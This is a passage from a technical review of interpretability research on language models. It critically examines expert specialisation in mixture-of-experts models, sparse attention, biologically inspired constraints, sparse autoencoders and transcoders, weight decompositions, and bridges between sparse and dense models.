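Herbst and colleagues also argue that a whole expert in an ordinary model usually has one specific job. They showed a language model 20 passages in which an expert wrote most strongly to the residual stream, and asked it to label the expert in one sentence. A second language model then used the label to distinguish ten more such passages from ten that activated other experts. The second model's F1 score was above 0.8 for most experts. One expert closes brackets in LaTeX, and another completes chemical names such as "glutamine".

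Other studies suggest that experts are polysemantic. *The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) cites findings that experts often respond to several kinds of input and that routing only weakly matches human topic categories. Lasy and colleagues tested this in OLMoE-1B-7B and gpt-oss-20b, two of the models that Herbst and colleagues had probed. For each expert, they used SAEs to find the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose it. They then sorted descriptions of all the features into about 50 groups by meaning.

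An expert's 20 features should all be in the same group if it handles one narrow subject, and in about 17 groups by chance if they are unrelated. Lasy and colleagues found an average of 10.8 groups per expert in one layer of OLMoE and 11.3 in one layer of gpt-oss-20b. One expert responded to both C/C++ preprocessor directives and "spices and herbs". With 50 groups in total, a broad subject such as medicine could cover several, so a count above one doesn't prove that an expert's features are unrelated. Lasy and colleagues accept that experts have some thematic coherence, but their results are hard to reconcile with each expert handling one narrow subject.

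They suggest two reasons for this mixing. Features from unrelated subjects are rarely active together, so they interfere little when they share an expert. Load balancing may also contribute. If a training batch contains only a few subjects, the router has to spread each subject over many experts to use all the experts equally.

A polysemantic expert can still contain monosemantic neurons, such as one for preprocessor directives and another for herbs. Lasy and colleagues similarly point out that the toy study measured interference in the experts' weights, not whether the router's choices had a single meaning. The neurons could also write to the same residual channels, making the channels hard to interpret even if every neuron were monosemantic. The results on neurons, routing and output channels are therefore compatible.

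The two studies disagree about whole experts, largely because they score descriptions differently. Herbst and colleagues use passages where the expert has its largest effect, and half of their test passages are positive. Lasy and colleagues use passages containing any token that the router sends to the expert, and only 15% of their test passages are positive. A model that always answers yes would have an F1 of 0.67 on the first test and 0.26 on the second.

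Lasy and colleagues also used their own test to evaluate the labelling method of Herbst and colleagues. The labels had an average F1 of 0.383 for gpt-oss-20b and 0.305 for OLMoE, where 19% of them were so narrow that they scored zero. Descriptions that combined up to 45 SAE features per expert did better, averaging 0.492 for gpt-oss-20b and 0.602 for OLMoE, but still left a lot of the routing unexplained. A short label can therefore describe an expert's strongest effects but miss much of what the router sends to it.

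The important question for Gao and colleagues' proposal is whether features inside an expert still share neurons. Lasy and colleagues suspect that each expert computes with unrelated features in superposition, which would cause little interference because those features rarely occur together. If they are right, routing may reduce interference between experts but leave superposition inside them, and the experts would still need sparse weights or another constraint to separate their features. Neither their study nor that of Herbst and colleagues settles this. Herbst and colleagues searched only for 58 chosen concepts, and Lasy and colleagues studied the router's choices, not the neurons inside the experts.

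## Constraints on attention, wiring length and the sign of activations

The constraints described so far limit how many weights, neurons or experts a network uses. Researchers have also tried limiting which tokens exchange information, preventing negative activations, and limiting the distance between connected neurons. Limits on attention work on a trained language model with 7 billion parameters, but the evidence for the other two constraints comes from much smaller networks.

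### How heads can share a feature

An attention head copies information from earlier tokens to the current one, and the outputs of all the heads in a layer add up in the residual stream. Suppose the prediction at the last token depends on a feature at an early token. One head can copy the whole signal, or ten heads can each copy a tenth of it. The total is the same, so the prediction loss is the same. But a researcher who ablates one of the ten heads removes only a tenth of the signal and may conclude that the head is unimportant.

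A single head can also carry several features. Each head in GPT-2 Small copies a vector of 64 numbers, which has room for many overlapping directions, so attention can mix features much as a layer of polysemantic neurons does. But spreading across heads doesn't by itself prove superposition, because the ten heads might be redundant copies of one another.

Ordinary attention does little to prevent spreading. The softmax gives every earlier token a positive weight, so even a head with nothing useful to copy adds a small amount from each of them.

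### Closing most of the connections

*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* adds an on/off gate to every possible connection, meaning one token attending to another within one head. The gate is open with probability σ(q · k), where q is the query, k is the key and σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability. If q · k is 4, the gate is open about 98% of the time, and if it is −4, about 2% of the time. A closed gate sets the connection's share of attention to exactly zero. The gates come from SPARTAN, a 2025 model that represents a scene as separate objects and predicts what happens next.

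Training starts from an existing language model and solves a constrained problem:

minimise the expected number of open gates, subject to prediction loss ≤ τ

The training objective is the number of open gates plus λ × (prediction loss − τ), where τ is a target that the researchers set close to the original model's loss. While the loss is below the target, λ shrinks and training closes more gates. If the loss rises above the target, λ grows until the loss returns to it. The number of open gates can differ between heads and between inputs, unlike in designs that keep a fixed number of connections for every token.

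| Model | Original loss | Target loss | Connections kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 3.48 | 3.50 | 0.22% |
| OLMo-7B | 2.25 | 2.29 | 0.44% |

The final losses were within 0.01 of the targets, which allow a small increase over the original loss. The abstract nonetheless describes this as retaining the original loss.

The GPT-2 experiment used sequences of 64 tokens, so each head has 2,080 possible connections if every token can attend to itself and all earlier tokens. Keeping 0.22% leaves about five, and most tokens receive nothing from a given head. OLMo's sequences had 512 tokens, so keeping 0.44% leaves nearly 600 connections per head, or about one per token. The same percentage therefore leaves more connections per token when the context is longer.

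Training took 7 days for GPT-2 and 14 days for OLMo on a single GPU, which is little compute compared with training a weight-sparse model from scratch. In a preliminary test with contexts of 8,192 tokens, a 1-billion-parameter model that kept about 0.4% of its connections found hidden text as reliably as its dense counterpart (0.919 versus 0.918).

### Smaller attention circuits

To find circuits, the researchers compared a prompt with an altered version with a different answer. They ranked the heads by how much each one affected the model's preference for the correct answer, then kept the highest-ranked heads until together they accounted for 90% of that preference. To continue a repeated string of letters, the original GPT-2 needed 61 heads and the sparse version nine.

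They tested each model on two more tasks, such as completing a sentence with the right name or choosing a year later than one in the prompt. The sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections. Comparing heads is fairer, because both versions of a model have the same number of them. The sparse GPT-2 has about 450 times fewer open connections overall, so its circuits would use fewer connections even if the model were no better organised.

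For each model, the researchers fixed the remaining components at zero or at their mean, whichever gave the smaller circuit. So the problems with ablation described earlier can also arise here, although ranking heads one at a time gives less opportunity to exploit them than searching over combinations does.

A second experiment tests more directly whether several heads share a feature. The researchers trained cross-layer transcoders on both versions of GPT-2 and traced how features at one token affect features at another. For the prompt `The opposite of "large" is`, more than forty heads in the original model carry 80% of the effect of the "large" features on the prediction "small". In the sparse model, five heads do, and all copy directly from the token "large" to the last token. Across ten such graphs, the sparse model needed 3.4 times fewer heads on average to account for 90% of a link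 between two features. Sparse attention thus reduced the sharing but did not eliminate it, since the five remaining heads still work in parallel. These results depend on the transcoders, which can misrepresent computations with several steps.

The penalty limits the number of connections but not what each connection carries. An open gate still lets through the head's whole value vector, which can contain several features at once. Concentrating each task in fewer heads could make the heads more polysemantic, because more tasks might share the same head. Circuit sizes can't rule this out, so it would be more informative to test how many roles each head has on ordinary text.

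The sparse model also reorganises the original computation to some extent. In GPT-2, the most important heads for two of the tasks overlapped by 40–50% between the sparse and original models. Individual connections overlapped by only 5–10%, compared with 2–5% for randomly matched heads. An explanation of the sparse model therefore may not apply to the original.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* lists the need to fine-tune a trained model as the main limitation of sparse attention. The dense value vectors seem a more serious limitation for disentangling, since fine-tuning keeps the method's compute requirements manageable.

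### Attention sinks and small heads

Softmax attention weights add up to 1, so an ordinary head must attend to something even when nothing is relevant. Many models send this unneeded attention to the first token, which acts as an attention sink. In the original GPT-2, attention to the first token stays high through the later layers. In the sparse version, it is almost zero from layer 5 on, presumably because a head can now do nothing by closing its gates.

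Gao and colleagues instead build sinks into some of their weight-sparse models. A sink lets a head attend to nothing, and it can also work as a threshold. Suppose a head can attend either to one token or to a sink with a score of 5. If the token's score is 2, it receives about 5% of the attention, and if its score is 8, it receives about 95%. The bracket-counting circuit described earlier uses a sink this way.

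Their impression that small heads are more monosemantic is anecdotal, but it has a plausible explanation. All the value channels in a head share one attention pattern, so the head can't copy one feature from one token and a second feature from another token without mixing them. A layer with 2,048 attention channels can have 128 heads of 16 channels but only 32 heads of 64, so small heads allow more separate patterns.

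### Nonnegative activations and an energy penalty

Biological neurons can't fire at a negative rate, and firing costs energy. Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, showed that these two facts can push each neuron to represent a single factor, meaning one of the independent variables behind the data. Their training loss has four parts:

loss = prediction error + β₁ × (negative activity) + β₂ × (sum of squared activations) + β₃ × (sum of squared weights)

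A ReLU can replace the penalty on negative activity. The weight penalty prevents the network from shrinking all its activations and compensating with larger weights in the next layer.

For example, let e₁ and e₂ be independent factors, uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, so each has a mean square of 1/3. If each neuron represents one factor, it needs a baseline of 1 to stay nonnegative, and its mean squared activation is 1/3 + 1. If the code is rotated by 45 degrees, one neuron represents (e₁ + e₂)/√2, which can reach −√2 because both factors can be −1 at once. It needs a baseline of √2, so its mean squared activation is 1/3 + 2, and the same is true of the other neuron.

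| Code for two factors | Total energy, negative values allowed | Total energy, nonnegative |
|---|---|---|
| One factor per neuron | 0.67 | 2.67 |
| Rotated by 45 degrees | 0.67 | 4.67 |

When activations can be negative, rotating the code doesn't change its energy, which leads to the ambiguity described in the first section. Requiring nonnegative activations makes codes that mix factors need more energy. Whittington and colleagues prove that, among nonnegative linear codes with a fixed total variance, every code with the least energy has at most one factor per neuron. A second theorem extends this to a network that receives only mixtures of the factors, if the mixing directions are orthogonal and equal in length.

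In their experiments, a network with one hidden layer learned to represent six factors separately, and removing any one of the constraints left the factors mixed. A network with five hidden layers separated the factors in every layer when the inputs were linear mixtures, but only in the later layers when the researchers cubed the inputs. On computer-generated images of 3D shapes, the constraints gave results competitive with methods designed for disentangling.

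### A correction, and a failure of sparsity

The published proof of the second theorem contained an error. A corrected version of the paper adds the assumption that every neuron is a linear function of the factors, and gives a counterexample for networks where this isn't true. Let u and v be the two factors after the 45-degree rotation, and use four neurons:

ReLU(u), ReLU(−u), ReLU(v) and ReLU(−v)

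Subtracting the second neuron from the first gives u exactly, and the other two give v. No neuron needs a baseline, so the total energy is 0.67, compared with 1.33 for the best linear code whose output weights have the same total size. However, all four neurons respond to both factors.

Rotating this code back so that each neuron responds to one factor leaves the energy at 0.67, because u² + v² equals e₁² + e₂². The energy penalty therefore gives the same value for the mixed and separated versions. ReLU networks can easily form such pairs of neurons, so the evidence for disentanglement in these networks comes from the experiments, not from the theorem.

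Whittington and colleagues also found that penalties encouraging sparse activations or sparse weights did not separate the factors. Their task may explain both failures, so the result is not necessarily evidence against weight-sparse models. The factors are almost never zero, so a preference for sparse activity doesn't suit the data. Counting connections suggests why the weight penalty also failed. In the six-factor task, the network receives six mixtures of the factors and produces six outputs that each depend on all the factors. A separated code needs 36 weights to unmix the inputs and another 36 to produce the outputs. A network that copies each mixture to its own neuron needs only 6 + 36, so a limit on weights favours leaving the factors mixed.

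The result was different for six categories, only one of which was present at a time. Both a penalty that encourages sparse activity and nonnegativity combined with the energy penalties separated them. Each feature of text is usually absent, so in this respect text features are more like the categories than like the six factors.

### Nonnegativity under superposition

The second theorem requires at least one neuron per factor, which a network in superposition lacks by definition. It also requires a linear readout with no error, which is impossible when there are more independent factors than neurons. The first theorem has neither requirement, but it fixes only the total variance, so a code that represents one factor and drops all the others can meet that constraint. An energy penalty, like weight sparsity, therefore needs a wide network to give every feature its own neuron.

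Another problem is that features of text often occur together, so they are not independent. Whittington and colleagues simulated an animal that had to track its own location and nearby objects. Separate neurons represented location and objects when the objects' positions changed between environments, but neurons mixed the two when the objects always stayed in the same places.

In a wide enough network, though, nonnegativity could discourage storing two features as opposite signs of one channel, an arrangement that weight sparsity allows. If activations can't be negative, that channel has to hold x₁ − x₂ + 1, and the baseline of 1 adds energy even when both features are absent. For features like those in the toy model of the first section, each present 10% of the time, the shared channel has an average energy of about 1.06, compared with a total of 0.07 for two separate channels. These figures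 are this report's own calculation from stored values, not measurements of a trained model.

The weight-sparse models of Gao and colleagues don't have this pressure in the residual stream. If their channels were nonnegative, the string-closing circuit would need a constant baseline or a second channel to store the quote type.

### Penalising long connections

Brains also keep most connections short, since long ones use more space and energy. In 2013, Clune and co-authors evolved very small modular networks by penalizing connections. In *Seeing is Believing* (2023), Liu, Gan and Tegmark adapted the idea to ordinary gradient training and called the method brain-inspired modular training.

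The method gives every neuron a position along its layer and adds a penalty to the prediction loss:

penalty = λ × Σ d|w|, with d = A × (distance along the layer) + y

Here w is a weight, d is the length of its connection, and y is the distance between layers. If A is 2 and y is 0.5, a weight of 1 adds 0.5 to the penalty when it connects neurons at the same position and 2.5 when it connects opposite ends of the two layers. Setting A to zero leaves an ordinary penalty on the absolute values of the weights.

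Gradient descent changes the weights but can't move a neuron to a better position. About every 200 steps, the procedure therefore takes the neurons with the largest total weights and swaps each with another neuron in its layer if this shortens the wiring. The swapped neurons keep all their weights, so the network's output doesn't change.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on small problems whose structure they mostly knew. When a network had to compute two formulas with no inputs in common, it split into two disconnected parts. Another network had to output x₁², x₁² + x₂² and x₁² + x₂² + x₃², and one of its layers ended up with three active neurons, one for each square. On handwritten digits, accuracy fell only from 98.5% to 98.0%. On the formulas, the error rose by a factor of about 1.3 to 11 but was still small.

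### Modules are not the same as features

A module is a group of neurons with many connections to one another and few to the rest of the network. The three neurons for the squares show that the method can separate features as well as modules. The separation of features probably comes from the penalty on absolute weights, not from the distances between neurons. Rotating a separated two-feature code by 45 degrees raises the sum of its absolute weights from 2 to 2.83, wherever the neurons are. Swapping neurons changes their positions but not the features on each neuron.

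Distance can still discourage some sharing. Suppose two features each need one input and one output connection of weight 1, and these connections lead to position 0.1 for one feature and 0.9 for the other. With the values of A and y above, the total penalty is 2 for two neurons at those positions and 5.2 for a single shared neuron in the middle. If both features have their connections at nearly the same position, sharing a neuron adds almost nothing to the penalty. The penalty therefore discourages mixing features from distant modules but does little to prevent mixing within a module.

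In one experiment by Liu and colleagues, the wiring became simple but the features didn't separate. They trained a small transformer to infer the slope of a line from one example and apply it to a new input. Few neurons remained active, and several of them correlated with the slope, but none determined it alone. Pairs of neurons encoded it nonlinearly.

Modules need not perform separate functions either. A network that added numbers modulo 59 formed three modules, and removing any one of them cut its accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%. Liu and colleagues compare this to majority voting, although a majority vote among three would often give the same result with one vote removed.

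Follow-up work on interpretability seems limited. Nainani (2024), in *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, compared the full method with four simpler ones on handwritten digits. To look for neurons that detect closed loops, Nainani copied activations from an image of an 8 into each network's processing of a 3, and from a 6 into a 5. Nainani reports that the full method gave better and sparser circuits, which were also faster to find.

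The study trained one network per method and calculated its uncertainty by resampling images, so the differences could partly reflect random variation between training runs. A neuron that helps to distinguish an 8 from a 3 also need not be a loop detector, because the digits differ in more than their loops. Liu and colleagues suggested fine-tuning large language models with the wiring penalty, but neither study tested this.

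## Separating features in a dense model that is already trained

The constraints described so far all change the model, through either its original training or later fine-tuning. Most language models in use are dense, so researchers also look for features without changing the model. They instead constrain the description of its activations or weights to use few active parts or few connections. The danger is that a sparse, accurate description may still be made of parts the model doesn't use.

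### Reconstructing an output or imitating a layer

An SAE and a transcoder both have many latents (hidden units) but few active ones. They differ in what they read. Let x be the input of an MLP block and y its output. Leaving out constants, the two objectives are:

| | SAE | Transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| Reads | The output y | The input x |
| Minimises the average of | ‖y − D·TopK(Ey)‖² | ‖y − D·TopK(Ex)‖² |
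| Assumes | Every output is a sum of a few directions from a fixed list | A wide layer with few active neurons can do the block's job |

The encoder E computes the latents, and the decoder D sums the learned directions, one per latent, for the latents that TopK keeps. Many SAEs penalize the sum of the latents instead of using TopK.

The SAE objective depends only on the outputs, so it would not distinguish two MLP blocks that produced the same set of outputs from their inputs in different ways. A transcoder also has to learn which inputs produce which output directions, so it has more information about the computation.

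### A test against known neurons

In an ordinary model, the true directions are unknown, so nobody can check which objective finds them. The model in *Sparse Transformer* keeps at most eight neurons active in each MLP block, so every output is a sum of a few known vectors, and these are the true directions. The researchers trained an SAE and a transcoder on the middle layer, each with 8,192 latents and eight active at a time, to match the layer's neurons. For each true direction, they found the learned direction with the highest cosine similarity, then averaged these similarities.

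The average cosine similarity was 0.709 for the transcoder (an angle of about 45 degrees) and 0.465 for the SAE (about 62 degrees). A rough calculation for random directions in 256 dimensions gives an average of about 0.24, so both methods learned something, but neither recovered the neurons well overall. Each method's average may combine neurons that it recovered almost exactly with others that it missed. The transcoder also predicted the layer's output better, with a normalised squared error of 0.01 compared with 0.038 for the SAE.

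The SAE's result looks surprising because the SAE receives the vector it has to reproduce, the data fit its assumption exactly, and it could in principle learn a decoder equal to the true vectors. The researchers suggest that an SAE can reconstruct its input with directions that are geometrically convenient but that the model doesn't use, while a transcoder has to reproduce the layer's behaviour across many inputs.

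A more specific explanation is that a one-step encoder can miss active features even when the decoder is right, as an earlier section described. Suppose the SAE estimates each neuron's activity by taking the inner product of y with that neuron's output vector. If the vectors are random and all eight active neurons have strength 1, interference makes the largest estimate among the 8,184 inactive neurons about 0.7. The SAE would usually select an inactive neuron over one active at strength 0.5, so the true directions may not give it the lowest error. A transcoder avoids this problem because its encoder can copy the layer's input weights, which lets it select the right neurons and reproduce the output exactly.

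This gives the transcoder an advantage that may not carry over to other models, since it has the same form as the layer it imitates. To check, the researchers trained both methods with four or 16 active latents, and with two other ways of enforcing sparsity, using three random seeds each. The transcoder's similarity was at least 1.5 times the SAE's in every case. With four active latents, for example, it was 0.661, compared with 0.378 for the SAE. The advantage therefore doesn't require the transcoder to use exactly the same activation rule as the layer, but every version still imitated a layer that was itself wide and sparse. The test shows that imitating a computation is a better way to find sparse neurons when they exist, but it doesn't show whether an ordinary dense layer has an equivalent set.

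### SAEs with random parts

Without known neurons to compare against, researchers judge SAEs by indirect measures such as reconstruction error and how easily someone can describe the latents. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether good scores on these measures show that an SAE has found real features. The paper shares three authors with *Sparse Transformer*.

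They began with artificial data whose true features they knew. They placed 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions, with 20 features active on average, and trained four kinds of SAE with 3,200 latents each. When all features were equally common, three of the four explained about 67% of the variance in the data but recovered almost none of the features. One, BatchTopK, which limits the average number of active latents over a batch, found only three of the 3,200 features with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. Plain TopK, which limits the number of active latents on every input, recovered 99.9%.

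TopK succeeded, so the data must have contained enough information to identify the features. The looser limits of the other designs allowed solutions that reconstructed the data fairly well with the wrong directions. TopK did much worse once some features were far rarer than others, as in real text. It recovered 43% of the features, while the other designs recovered 7–9%, almost all of them among the most common.

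The researchers then used a real language model, Gemma-2-2B, to compare ordinary SAEs with versions in which they fixed part of the SAE at random values and trained the rest. In a "soft-frozen" decoder, each direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The table gives results for BatchTopK with 160 active latents.

| Version of the SAE | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
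|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Random decoder, matched to the spread of real activations | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Random encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Probing measures how accurately the single best latent predicts a concept, such as the language of a text. Guessing would score 0.5. Editing measures whether changing some latents can alter one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without altering others, such as the language people speak there. On AutoInterp, the description test from an earlier section, the soft-frozen version scored 0.88 and the fully trained version scored 0.90.

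Korznikov and colleagues overstate their results when they say that their baselines match fully trained SAEs. The headline figures use the best baseline for each measure, and no single baseline does well on all of them. When they compared 30 pairs of trained and partly random SAEs on each measure, the trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 for variance explained, in 21 for probing and in 20 for editing. The more defensible conclusion is that learning the directions raises scores on these measures less than researchers had assumed.

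The most successful baseline is also less random than it sounds, because a cosine of 0.8 allows each direction to turn by about 37 degrees. With 73,728 latents in 2,304 dimensions, the nearest random direction to any given feature starts with a cosine of about 0.09. Turning it towards the feature by the full 37 degrees raises this to about 0.67, which is close to the similarity the transcoder reached in the test on known neurons. Korznikov and colleagues prove that a soft-frozen direction almost certainly can't coincide with an arbitrary feature, but it can still learn a good part of one.

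Their tighter limits are therefore more informative. With a minimum cosine of 0.95, the nearest latent could reach only about 0.40, yet the editing score was still 0.681. A completely random decoder did clearly worse on editing in the layer shown in the table, but in a later layer it scored 0.493, close to the fully trained SAE's 0.512. In some layers, editing scores are therefore weak evidence of whether the directions are right.

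Another check randomises the language model and trains the SAE normally. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) found that SAEs produced similarly interpretable latents from random and trained transformers. Latents can respond to recognisable patterns because the patterns are in the text, so an interpretable latent need not show what a model has learned. This is a smaller problem for the AutoInterp scores of the sparse model's neurons in an earlier section, because those neurons are part of the model and the dense neurons in the comparison were scored the same way.

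### Measures that do separate trained from random SAEs

No one seems to have directly rebutted Korznikov and colleagues, but later work gives a more favourable picture of what training adds. *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (2026) evaluated SAEs by ablation and found that a trained SAE beat an untrained one by a factor of 2.1 but a soft-frozen one by only 1.19, so most of the advantage came from the encoder. The trained directions had a median cosine similarity of only 0.23 to their starting points, which is evidence against the idea that SAEs succeed while barely moving from their random start, although Korznikov and colleagues had seen little movement in the first 10% of training.

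Shi and colleagues also describe a test by Makelov and co-authors on the known circuit for indirect-object identification, in which a model has to choose the right name to end a sentence. SAEs with random decoders were markedly worse than trained ones at controlling this behaviour through a few latents. Both this test and the editing test change activations, so the gap between random and trained decoders apparently depends on how specific the change has to be, not just on whether the test is causal.

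Training time may matter as well. *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* trained SAEs from different random seeds and compared the directions they learned. On a small transformer that does modular arithmetic, the reconstruction error had stopped improving by epoch 20, but the SAEs still agreed no more than random ones would. Agreement kept rising for over 1,000 epochs and eventually reached 2.4 times the random level. On Pythia-410M, it reached 4.3 to 4.7 times the random level with enough training. Stopping when the error levelled off would therefore have produced a largely arbitrary set of directions. But agreement doesn't prove that the directions are correct, since two SAEs can learn the same wrong ones.

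The measures need testing too. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), Chanin examined the standard suite of SAE tests and advises against using two of them at their usual settings. Neither is among the four that Korznikov and colleagues used. Chanin also cites a finding that only about 30% of features recur when researchers retrain the same SAE from a different seed. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of evaluation methods, not a verdict on SAEs, and they did not run their baselines on transcoders.

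### Making the connections between features sparse

SAEs can represent a layer's input and output with few active latents each, even when every output latent depends on every active input latent. In that case, a list of features explains little about how the layer computes its output. In 2025, Farnik and co-authors proposed Jacobian SAEs, which also penalise these dependencies. Gao and colleagues group this work with other attempts to find constraints beyond sparse activations.

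The idea is to train one SAE on a component's input and another on its output. If z is the list of input latents and u the list of output latents, the objective has the form:

loss = error of both SAEs + λ × Σ |∂uᵢ/∂zⱼ|

The penalty sums the absolute values of the entries in the Jacobian of the output latents with respect to the input latents. Each dictionary may have tens of thousands of latents, but most of the derivatives are zero because most latents are inactive. If 32 latents are active on each side, at most 1,024 derivatives are nonzero on any one input. If each active output latent depended on only four input latents, 128 would be nonzero.

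If two dictionaries reconstruct the activations equally well, the penalty could favour the one whose features have simpler relationships. This resembles the earlier theorems about nonlinear mixtures, but those theorems don't cover superposition, so they don't guarantee that a Jacobian SAE finds the true features.

A derivative can also be small even when there is a dependency. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(z₁ + z₂ − 1), and both latents are 0.4. The sum is below the threshold, so both derivatives are zero, but raising z₁ to 1 would activate the neuron. The Jacobian describes small changes around one input, so a researcher who wants to know the effect of removing a feature still has to ablate it.

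### Splitting the weights into components

Parameter decomposition looks for the parts of a computation directly in the weights. It writes the model's weights as a sum of components and tries to use as few as possible on each input. In Yan and colleagues' summary, attribution-based parameter decomposition, which Braun and co-authors introduced in 2025, also requires each component to be simple.

The two-dimensional identity matrix shows why the second requirement matters. It is the sum of one component that copies the first coordinate and one that copies the second. It is also the sum of two components that copy the diagonal directions, (1, 1) and (1, −1), scaled to length one. For the input (1, 0), the first pair uses only one component, while the second uses both, which contribute (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5). When inputs usually contain one feature at a time, requiring sparse use selects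 the pair that keeps the features apart. The bias therefore depends on the data as well as the weights, and it does not separate features that always occur together.

Stochastic parameter decomposition, also from 2025, made the optimisation more scalable. Its successor, which Yan and colleagues call VPD, extended the approach to language models. Bushnaq and colleagues used VPD on a 67-million-parameter model in the adversarial ablation work described earlier. Each VPD component reads one direction and writes one direction, and a trained selector determines which components matter for each input.

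Yan and colleagues tried VPD on a single matrix of GPT-2 Small. With its original objective, which compares the model's final predictions, VPD improved only after much longer training, and its loss then levelled off too high for a fair comparison of circuits. It reached the required loss when it was trained to match the matrix's outputs instead. This suggests that VPD can be hard to optimise, but one matrix is an unusual setting for a method that can decompose a whole model, and Yan and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own method.

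### Factorising the weights into sparse matrices

The competing method is Sparse Weight Decomposition, the factorisation of a weight matrix W into sparse matrices A and B from an earlier section. Its objective is:

minimise the average of ‖hW − hAB‖², with at most K nonzero entries in A and B together

Here h is an activation vector from sample text, so the method fits its limited number of weights to inputs that the model actually receives. Another version uses no text and makes AB as close as possible to W. With at most a quarter of the original number of weights, this version had a relative error of 0.366 in the weights, compared with 0.415 for the version that uses text. The version that uses text still gave better predictions, so weights closer to the original do not always produce behaviour closer to the original.

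The largest model in the study is Qwen3.5-27B, in which Yan and colleagues replaced one matrix. The largest complete replacement was of GPT-2 Small, as described earlier. The main result for single matrices is that the method matched the prediction loss of trained methods such as transcoders with less than 1% of the data. On GPT-2 Small, it came close to the original loss with a few thousand tokens, while the alternatives needed about a million.

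The circuits from the factorised matrix also had fewer connections than those from transcoders or VPD at the same level of task performance. To check whether this came from the zeros or from splitting the matrix in two, Yan and colleagues compared the sparse factorisation with exact factorisations into dense matrices, which needed more connections. Part of that difference arises because each unit in a dense factorisation has more connections to count. In the GPT-2 matrix they used, a dense unit has 3,840, while a sparse one has about 1,500 when half the weights remain. They report that the sparse circuits generally needed fewer units as well, which is better evidence that they are simpler.

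On two of four tasks, the circuits in the full factorised replacement of GPT-2 Small were about as good as those in a model trained with sparse weights. On the other two, removing the sparse model's circuits hardly hurt performance or even improved it, while removing the factorised model's circuits did hurt it. But that sparse model kept about a third of its weights and had no limit on activations, so it is a weak stand-in for the models of Gao and colleagues.

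It is less clear that the method separates features. Its units are linear, with no threshold to remove interference, so a unit responds to anything that activates its input channels. Each matrix in GPT-2 Small also gets only 768 units, too few to give every feature its own unit if there are many thousands of features. Yan and colleagues inspected six important units from a circuit that compares numbers. Four seemed to respond to numbers, quantities or measurements, and the other two to syntax or named entities. They warn that the units depend on the sample text, the starting point and the sparsity budget, so another run could split the same matrix differently. The method can find connections worth studying with little compute, but a transcoder is better suited to disentangling superposition because it has a threshold and more latents.

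### Bridges between a sparse and a dense model

The methods above mostly describe one layer or matrix at a time. Gao and colleagues tried training a whole weight-sparse model to act as a readable counterpart of a dense one. They connected the two models with a bridge before every attention block and every MLP block. Each bridge has an encoder that turns the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and a decoder that turns them back.

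A bridge's encoder applies a linear map and then limits the number of nonzero values, and its decoder is linear. A bridge is therefore like an SAE whose latents are the residual channels of a separate sparse model. Unlike ordinary SAE latents, these channels must also let the sparse model compute the next layer's channels using a small number of weights.

Training combines the usual next-token loss with three terms:

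1. **Translation error.** At every bridge, the encoder has to predict the sparse model's activations from the dense model's, and the decoder has to do the reverse. The loss is the normalised squared error in both directions.
2. **Dense to sparse.** The dense model processes the text up to one bridge, the encoder translates its activations, and the sparse model finishes the computation. The loss is the KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities, between the resulting prediction and the dense model's own.
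3. **Sparse to dense.** The sparse model starts, the decoder translates, and the dense model finishes. The target is again the dense model's own prediction.

The translation error alone would penalise all errors of the same size equally, even though some hardly affect the prediction and others change it completely. The two terms with mixed models penalise the errors that affect the output. Ideally, training would cover every mixture of sparse and dense blocks. A four-layer model has eight blocks, so there are 256 mixtures. The loss covers only the 16 or so with a single switch between models, so nothing directly trains the models to work together when the computation switches back and forth.

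### Two steering experiments

To test the bridges, Gao and colleagues changed one channel in the sparse model and translated the change to the dense model. They measured how much the channel differed between two prompts with opposite answers, multiplied this difference by the bridge's vector for that channel and by a steering strength between 0 and 1, and added the result to the dense model's activations. For example, if a channel is 2 for double quotes and −2 for single quotes, steering from double to single with a strength of 0.5 adds −2 times the vector. They also rescaled the bridge because the two models' residual streams have different sizes.

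In the first experiment, the prompt contained a string that opened with a double quote. A channel at the input to the sparse model's last attention block represents the type of quote. When the researchers steered this channel towards its value for a single quote, the dense model's probability of closing the string with a single quote rose steeply.

The other experiment used code in which a colon should follow `while True` but a new line should follow `return True`. One channel at the input to the last MLP block was strongly negative throughout lines that begin with a word such as `if` or `while` and so end in a colon. The researchers gave the dense model a prompt ending in `return True` and steered this channel towards its value for `while True`. The probability of a colon rose, but less steeply than the probability of a single quote had in the first experiment. Gao and colleagues interpret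 this to mean that the steering changed only part of what the dense model represents about the line. The rest of the information may be in other channels, which would fit their finding that concepts in sparse models are often still spread over several nodes.

Gao and colleagues rightly call these results preliminary, since the experiments cover one four-layer dense model and two hand-picked channels. Training also explains part of the success, because the third loss term trains the decoder to produce activations that lead the dense model to the right prediction. Activations typical of a single-quoted string should therefore make it predict a single quote. The more informative finding is that changing one channel was enough for a large effect. It would help to know whether the bridge gives a more precise change than a simpler method, such as adding the difference between the dense model's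 activations on the two prompts.

Steering also can't show that the two models compute their answers the same way. The dense model could store the quote type in a direction the bridge has found, but retrieve it through many overlapping heads instead of the single head in the sparse circuit. A stronger test would use the sparse circuit to predict where the dense model fails. Gao and colleagues did this for long nested lists, but with models that had no bridges. Another stronger test would apply bridges to the model in *Sparse Transformer*, whose neurons are known, and measure how many of those neurons the sparse model's channels recover.

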